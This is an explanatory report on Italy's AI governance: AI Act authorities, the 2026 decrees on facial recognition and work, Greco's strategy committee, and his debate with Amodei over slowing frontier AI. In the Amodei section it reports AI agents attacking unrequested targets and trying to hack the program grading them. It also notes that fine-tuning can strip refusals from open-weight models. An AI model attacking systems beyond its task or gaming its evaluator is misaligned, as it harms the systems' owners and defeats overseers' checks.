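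Parliament now has a right to regular information, which it lacked under the Draghi programme. But the office that prepares the strategy still assesses its results, and without targets Parliament cannot tell whether officials have done enough.

The OECD did not list the register of datasets and models among Italy's main data and computing initiatives. It carried out its survey in the year the strategy came out, so the omission shows only that the register was not an early priority. By then the government had put more effort into its older plan to move public data into secure cloud centres. That plan received €373.8 million in recovery money for the first administrations to migrate.

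### The authorities and their independence

The committee had proposed a new agency to supervise the AI Act. The government decided to use AgID and ACN, and left the details to a decree of 51 articles. The division of work appears in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the draft sent to Parliament in July:

| Authority | Task |
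|---|---|
| AgID | Designates and monitors the bodies that certify AI systems |
| ACN | Supervises the market in general; contact point for the EU |
| Banca d'Italia | Systems that banks use to judge creditworthiness |
| IVASS (insurance) | Systems for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance |
| CONSOB (financial markets) | Shares the financial sector, although neither category on the current EU list falls to it |
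| Garante (privacy) | High-risk systems in policing, migration, justice and elections |

ACN can demand information from suppliers and inspect them without notice. If it disagrees with a product-safety authority over who is responsible for a case, the enterprise ministry calls them together to settle it. The committee had not said how to settle such disputes. The arrangement is cheaper than a new agency, but a company with an unusual product may still have to deal with several offices, which the committee had hoped to avoid.

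The main objection to putting AgID and ACN in charge is that they are not independent enough of the government. The AI Act obliges national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, but ACN answers to the prime minister, who appoints its director, and AgID is also a government agency. In March 2024 Pasquale Stanzione, then president of the privacy authority, wrote to Parliament and the government that his institution already had the necessary competence and independence. The government kept AgID and ACN in charge, but in the decree it gave the privacy authority the most sensitive areas, where the AI Act calls for that kind of independent supervisor. This answers the objection for policing and border control, but not for an AI system that a ministry buys for some other purpose and ACN then has to inspect.

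A second objection is that the decree provides no new funds for the authorities, although inspecting AI systems takes specialists. In its draft technical report (Governo italiano, 2026), the government replies that the new tasks fit those ACN already performs, that ACN's funding has grown steadily since 2021, and that its staff could reach 669 in 2026. This is a fair point about ACN's size, but cybersecurity work is growing too, and the staff total does not show how many people will have time to examine AI.

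### The decrees of 2026

On 10 June 2026 the Council of Ministers gave preliminary approval to two decrees implementing the law, one on authorities, training and work, and the other on policing and liability. In the communiqué reproduced in ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 177 del 10 giugno* (2026), the government described Italy as the first nation with a comprehensive legal framework of its own for AI, fully consistent with the AI Act. The 2023 committee had warned against adding more national law on top of the act. Every EU country has to name authorities and set penalties, but the first decree's rules on work and training go further.

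The government was in a hurry because the law gave it twelve months to adopt the decrees. When Luca Ciriani, the minister for relations with Parliament, sent the first decree to the Senate on 3 July, he asked the committees to begin before the opinions of the regions, the privacy authority, ACN and AgID had arrived. The privacy authority gave its opinion on 29 July (Garante Privacy, 2026). Meanwhile, the EU had amended the AI Act on 8 July to simplify how countries and companies apply it. *Osservatorio 2 2026* lists this change among the year's main legal developments (Casalini, Stringhi and Zampone, 2026).

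The Council of Ministers gave both decrees final approval on 4 August, with changes. Such a decree takes effect only after the president issues it and the official gazette publishes it.

Several provisions of the first decree take up ideas from the strategy. The decree brings forward the regulatory sandboxes, with preference for small firms and start-ups. Universities will have to teach some minimum content on AI, and the university ministry will check their progress every year, using indicators it develops with the national evaluation agency (Bosco, 2026, *IA, il governo affida a università e ricerca la regia della strategia*). The teaching requirement is close to the committee's proposal for AI teaching in all degree courses. The decree also encourages doctorates that companies help to fund.

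An employer may not hire, dismiss or discipline someone based solely on automated processing, and a dismissal that breaks this rule is void. In August the government added that searching for and selecting candidates does not count as a final hiring decision, even when it excludes an applicant from the next stage. The rules therefore protect employees much more strongly than applicants whom a program filters out.

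The second decree caused the bigger argument, over police use of facial recognition, which also divided the governing parties. In late July a European Commission spokesperson said that the AI Act prohibits facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces, and the prime minister's office replied that Italy would continue to respect European law, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). The act's ban is narrower than the spokesperson's remark suggested. It covers live recognition by police in public places, with a few exceptions for serious cases, but the act allows recognition on recorded images under strict conditions.

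The August compromise relies on this distinction. Police may store video from squares, stadiums and demonstrations, but may run facial recognition on it only after a crime, to confirm the identity of someone who is already a suspect. They must delete the images after seven days and may not build a permanent biometric archive. Prosecutors and judges share responsibility for authorising facial recognition. The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, told critics that "the machine decides nothing" (Vinciguerra, 2026, *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*). His answer addresses the fear of automatic decisions, but people who worry about being filmed at a demonstration may find the seven-day limit more reassuring.

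### The 2026 committee

Greco's second committee began work in June 2026, with Butti present. Butti said he wanted a strategy that would turn the opportunities of Law 132/2025 and the AI Act into "concrete development, trust and responsible innovation", according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Governo*.

It has thirteen members:

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Returning from 2023 | Gianluigi Greco, Paolo Benanti, Marco Camisani Calzolari, Giuliano Noci, Edoardo Carlo Raffiotta |
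| Nominated from within government | Rosita D'Angiolella (prime minister's office), Giorgio Maria Tosi Beleffi (enterprise ministry), Valentina Cardinale (university ministry), Barbara Caputo (defence ministry) |
| Heads of scientific organisations | Andrea Lenzi (CNR), Andrea Orlandini (AIxIA) |
| Other academics | Rebecca Montanari (Bologna), Emilio Tosi (Milano-Bicocca) |

Nine of the fourteen experts from 2023 are gone, among them three of the four computer scientists and engineers. The most important change is the group of government nominees. Three come from the ministries that the prime minister's office must consult under Article 19, so the committee can hear a ministry's objections while it is still writing. Butti asked two of the three ministers for names in February but did not write to the defence minister until April, and the answer came the day before he signed the decree. The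 2024 strategy contained little about military uses of AI, and Caputo's presence suggests that the next one may cover them more fully.

The ministries' nominees may also make the text more cautious, because they will hesitate to promise what their ministers cannot fund. That could improve on the 2024 plan.

No committee member represents companies or trade unions, and several members, including Greco as a rector, lead institutions that could gain from the strategy's research spending. The decree partly addresses this. The Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri specified that the committee can hold hearings with businesses, researchers, local authorities and unions, and that Butti's office can change its membership if a conflict of interest arises. Members receive neither pay nor expenses.

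They must also keep their meetings and any studies they carry out secret. This may help ministry officials speak freely, but it means outsiders cannot see which proposals the committee has rejected or whether it has examined why parts of the first strategy stalled.

The labour ministry has no nominee, although retraining was a large part of the 2024 strategy. It has its own observatory on AI at work, which Law 132/2025 created. In December 2026 the observatory's steering committee approved updated guidelines and a separate strategy for 2027–2029, according to Italpress' *Intelligenza artificiale e lavoro, approvate la Strategia 2027-2029 e le Linee guida* (2026). Greco's committee will have to fit its employment proposals around those decisions.

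The committee must finish by 31 January 2027, though Butti can call it back afterwards. Its strategy is meant to cover 2026–2028, so even if the committee meets the deadline, 2026 will be over before ministers can approve the text. The 2023 committee also missed a 31 January deadline.

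## Greco on AI risk and regulation, and Italy's position on the EU AI Act

While the 2026 committee met behind closed doors, Greco, its coordinator, continued to give his own views on AI in public. He gave the clearest of them on 14 September 2026, in reply to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic. Two days earlier, Amodei had called on the industry to slow the pace at which it makes AI models more capable (CP24, *Anthropic CEO calls for ‘pacing the frontier’ of AI race*, 2026). Greco called the idea *velleitaria*, Italian for a plan that people have no real means of carrying out, but credited Amodei with bringing the subject to a wider public (Consuelo, *Intelligenza artificiale, rallentare sviluppo è velleitario*, 2026).

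A report from the previous day, by Consuelo (2026), in *Greco, pause nello sviluppo IA velleitarie per l'innovazione*, gives most of the argument:

1. Given how innovation works around the world today, a slowdown is unrealistic.
2. The risks are as real as the opportunities, so people should work together to steer AI towards safer solutions.
3. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, help with this because researchers can examine them and find flaws early.
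4. Governing AI also takes independent checks, clear rules and widespread skills.
5. Europe has already taken this road, and other countries should converge on it.

### Is a slowdown unrealistic?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed pacing, meaning that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. Consuelo wrote that Amodei had asked for a pause, which is not quite right, because Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

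Amodei gave two reasons for the change of pace. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

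The plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the speed of unchecked progress, and governments help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

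In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Greco and Amodei therefore agree about a general pause but disagree about whether the leading companies can slow down together.

Greco has a good case on the international side. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If so, a slowdown in the United States alone would not be enough. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, draws the opposite conclusion from Greco's. He proposes pausing research and development as soon as possible, using the pause to show China that the offer is serious, and trying very hard to negotiate. Development would resume only if the talks failed,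 and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

The case for Greco's pessimism is weaker for the companies. He spoke of innovation in general, but Amodei's plan concerns only a handful of firms. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that two of their leaders, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favourably. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These measures make it easier to check what companies do, but they do not in themselves limit anyone's speed, so they are some evidence against his pessimism but do not disprove it.

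Karpf, a critic of technology executives, objects to Greco's first step. He rejects the idea that any AI future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies can profit from. He is just as doubtful about Amodei, whose company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Greco's call for independent checks and clear rules is a reasonable answer to that question.

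Greco's argument also has an internal tension, because if competition between countries makes a joint slowdown impossible, it should also make it hard for them to converge on European rules. He could reply that governments would accept a safety check more readily than a long delay because it burdens companies less. That may be true of a quick check, but a serious one takes time, and requiring a company to pass it before releasing a model slows the company down, which is close to what Amodei means by pacing.

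### What open weights can and cannot do

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that a computer adjusts during training. If a company keeps them on its own servers, outsiders can send the model questions and study its answers. Outsiders who have the weights can also look inside the model as it works, retrain it to see whether it has hidden abilities, and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. They do not need the company's permission, which matters if the results may embarrass it.

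This is what Greco means by democratising safety. The comparison with open-source software is limited, though. A programmer who finds a mistake in source code can usually identify and correct the faulty line, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, and developers who publish the weights often do not publish the training data.

Some useful checks do not need the weights. Greco explained one in slides for an October 2024 talk. Suppose a model uses people's income, age and sex to make a prediction and is right 95% of the time. To find out how much it relies on sex, one can shuffle that column so that people receive one another's entries, and run the model again. If the accuracy drops sharply, the model was depending on sex. If it stays the same, the model was probably not using it, or it was getting the same information from another column. An inspector needs only the data and the ability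 to run the model, which a law could require a company to provide.

The main objection to open weights is that a developer cannot take them back. If a flaw lets users trick a chatbot into helping with a cyberattack, a company that keeps the model on its own servers can correct it for everybody at once. If the weights are public, the company can release a better version, but an attacker will keep the old one. Openness may help researchers find the flaw sooner and still leave the public less protected.

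An attacker may not need a flaw. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers have shown repeatedly since 2023 that a short, cheap round of further training can remove most of these refusals. The developer cannot monitor what people then do with the model, because they run it on their own machines.

How much this matters depends on what the model can do. A small model such as Minerva is useful to researchers and would add little to what a criminal can already find. Releasing a model that can carry out the sort of attack Amodei described would be more dangerous. The AI Act makes a similar distinction. It exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. Greco's argument, as reported, should include such a limit but does not.

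Amodei's embedded evaluators are one way to get outside inspection without publishing the weights. But only a few people get access, and somebody has to choose them. Researchers at an Italian university would probably not be among them, whereas they can use an open-weight model on the same terms as anyone else. Open models also suit a country that wants to build specialised systems but cannot afford to train the largest ones from scratch.

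### Human error and responsibility

A week after his reply to Amodei, Greco spoke at a lecture that the trade union UIL organised at his university. CalabriaNews24's *Intelligenza artificiale, Greco* reported his warning that human and design errors can have greater consequences as systems become more advanced. He said people must therefore be able to verify and control the systems, and it must be clear who is responsible for them. He also asked the audience to separate the publicity around AI from what it can do, and not to credit systems with abilities that still depend on how people design and use them.

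This is a sensible approach for the law because it stops a company from blaming its software. If an AI agent breaks into somebody's computer, the people who built or deployed it should be held responsible for the damage. But responsibility is easier to assign after an accident than before one. The agents in the OpenAI incident attacked targets unrelated to their task. One can call that a design error, but the designers did not know they had made it, and developers cannot yet reliably rule out such behaviour in advance.

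Greco does not appear to have said in public what he thinks about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, or about the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. His remarks on verification and control would apply to both problems, but he has not said what a verifier should look for or who should stop a model that fails.

Greco's emphasis has shifted. In March 2022, eight days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the news agency Adnkronos interviewed him about weapons that use AI. In the 2024 slides, he wrote that the problem is not AI but how we intend to use it. By September 2026, he was also talking about flaws in the models themselves and who should be able to inspect them. This addition is useful because a flaw in a general-purpose model can affect thousands of applications.

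Greco was already warning about unreliable models in 2024. One slide showed how a chatbot responded when asked what Sergio Mattarella, Italy's president, had said after Italy beat Spain at that summer's European football championship. Italy had lost the match, but the chatbot accepted the false premise and invented a statement expressing Mattarella's satisfaction and pride in the team.

### Jobs and universities

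At the UIL lecture, Greco presented AI mainly as a support for human work that could take over repetitive, monotonous or especially heavy tasks and give people more time for work that needs judgement, creativity or contact with others. This is plausible for many jobs, but it leaves open what happens to people whose jobs are mostly repetitive, and whether employers will use the time saved to improve the work or to cut staff.

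Greco ended his 2024 slides with a warning that AI can multiply wealth but also increase inequality. Prime minister Giorgia Meloni was more alarmed. In a February 2024 interview with the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, reported by Blitz Quotidiano, she said that AI could wipe out the middle class and that algorithms might quickly replace even highly qualified workers. Five months later the 2023 committee, made up of the government's own experts, played down such forecasts.

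Greco said at an October 2026 event in Rome for more than a hundred university representatives that he wants students and teachers to make the best use of AI to help them learn, according to Zazoom. At Didacta, an education fair, he described training as a strategic lever for innovation, not an emergency response to technological change. His university is applying a similar idea to laboratory safety by preparing trainers in each department to teach its students and staff.

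The rectors' conference and Google for Education held the Rome event jointly. Universities can hardly avoid dealing with large foreign suppliers, and Greco's job at the conference includes helping them do it well. That job is in tension with his role on the 2023 committee, which had warned against dependence on such suppliers. Students who learn with one company's tools are likely to keep using them at work.

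### Italy and the rules for foundation models

The AI Act originally classified AI by its use. According to Greco's slides, it bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts strict conditions on high-risk ones in fields such as health, hiring and justice. Chatbots must meet transparency duties, and the Act largely leaves spam filters alone. Foundation models did not fit this scheme, because a developer who releases one cannot know all the uses that other companies will find for it. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for the developers themselves.

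Italy opposed binding rules of this kind. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the final text of the AI Act, Italy signed a joint paper with France and Germany in favour of "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. Under their proposal, developers would publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's capabilities and limits. There would be no penalties at first, but sanctions could follow if companies repeatedly broke the code.

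Italian researchers answered on 26 November with the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*. They asked the government to work for clear rules on generative models and wrote that model cards and voluntary codes were not enough. AIxIA, of which Greco was then president, signed as an association, as did the FAIR foundation. AIxIA therefore publicly opposed the approach the government had just supported, although the letter politely asked it to "continue" its efforts.

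Greco is not among the individual signatories. Both of AIxIA's vice-presidents, Davide Bacciu and Chiara Ghidini, signed by name, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Greco's new post on the 2023 committee, which Butti had presented to the press less than three weeks earlier, does not by itself explain his absence, because Rita Cucchiara was also a member and signed.

The letter's argument was mainly economic. For example, a company with ten employees in Bologna could build a program for sorting job applications on top of a large American model. Because hiring is a high-risk use, the company would have to show that its program is accurate and fair, but it could not see the data that shaped the model or make the developer explain them. Rules for developers would require them to hand over at least some of this information, so that the small company would not carry the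 whole legal burden for something it does not control.

The governments feared that strict rules would hold back the few European companies that build foundation models. That was a real concern for France and Germany, which had promising developers in Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Many more Italian companies would use these models than build them, so the researchers' position was probably closer to Italy's economic interest.

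Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that was closer to the letter than to the joint paper. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The deal kept codes of practice as a way for companies to show that they comply, but the Commission can fine those that break the rules. Italy and the other 26 governments endorsed the text in February 2024, and the Council adopted it in May.

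Greco's slides from that October are out of date on this point. Under the heading of the AI Act and ChatGPT, he listed duties such as using only well-governed datasets and reducing energy consumption, which come from the Parliament's 2023 proposal, not the final law. He viewed the act favourably overall, and wrote that its purpose is to protect citizens by giving AI systems a kind of certificate of conformity, without limiting research or technological development. He also praised the national AI bill and called its billion euros of venture capital essential for closing the gap between Italy's strong research and its weak effect on industry.

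Italy's position on the later changes to the act is less clear. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The EU adopted its amendment in July 2026. The 2023 committee's warning against over-regulation would be a reason to welcome a delay, but Greco's call for independent checks is a reason to be wary, since a delay could let companies put off those checks.

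### The ChatGPT block and the G7

Italy had earlier tried much more direct regulation. On 30 March 2023 the privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. The authority objected that the company did not properly inform the people whose data it collected and had no sufficient legal basis for using so much personal data to train its algorithms. Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* records that the authority then offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by 30 April.

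ChatGPT came back on 28 April. OpenAI had added an online form through which people could object to the use of their data, expanded its privacy policy and made it visible at sign-up. It applied many of these changes across Europe, according to *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The episode shows that a single national authority can change how a large foreign company behaves, though Italian users lost access for four weeks. The dispute was about personal data, however, and did nothing to slow the development of more capable models.

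In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine, and OpenAI said it would appeal. Law 132/2025 left the authority's powers intact, according to the Senate record that Astrid (2025) published. Neither Greco nor AIxIA seems to have taken a public position on the block.

Italy returned to voluntary measures during its G7 presidency in 2024. The group had adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under Japan's presidency the year before, and the leaders now agreed to work on a label for companies that follow it. Labour was another priority, in keeping with Meloni's worries about the middle class, and in September the labour ministers adopted an action plan on AI at work. Italy also promoted guidance on AI for small firms and public offices, and an AI hub for development projects with African countries. The 2023 committee covered some of the same subjects, but Greco does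 not seem to have taken part in the G7 negotiations.

Pope Francis addressed the leaders at their June summit in Puglia and called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, the subject closest to Greco's 2022 interview. The AI Act does not cover military systems, so a ban would need a separate agreement. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical to AI in 2026, and Il Quotidiano del Sud interviewed Greco about it in *Ai, il rettore Unical Greco* (2026). One question was whether the AI Act is enough when a few large companies control the data, the algorithms and the infrastructure.
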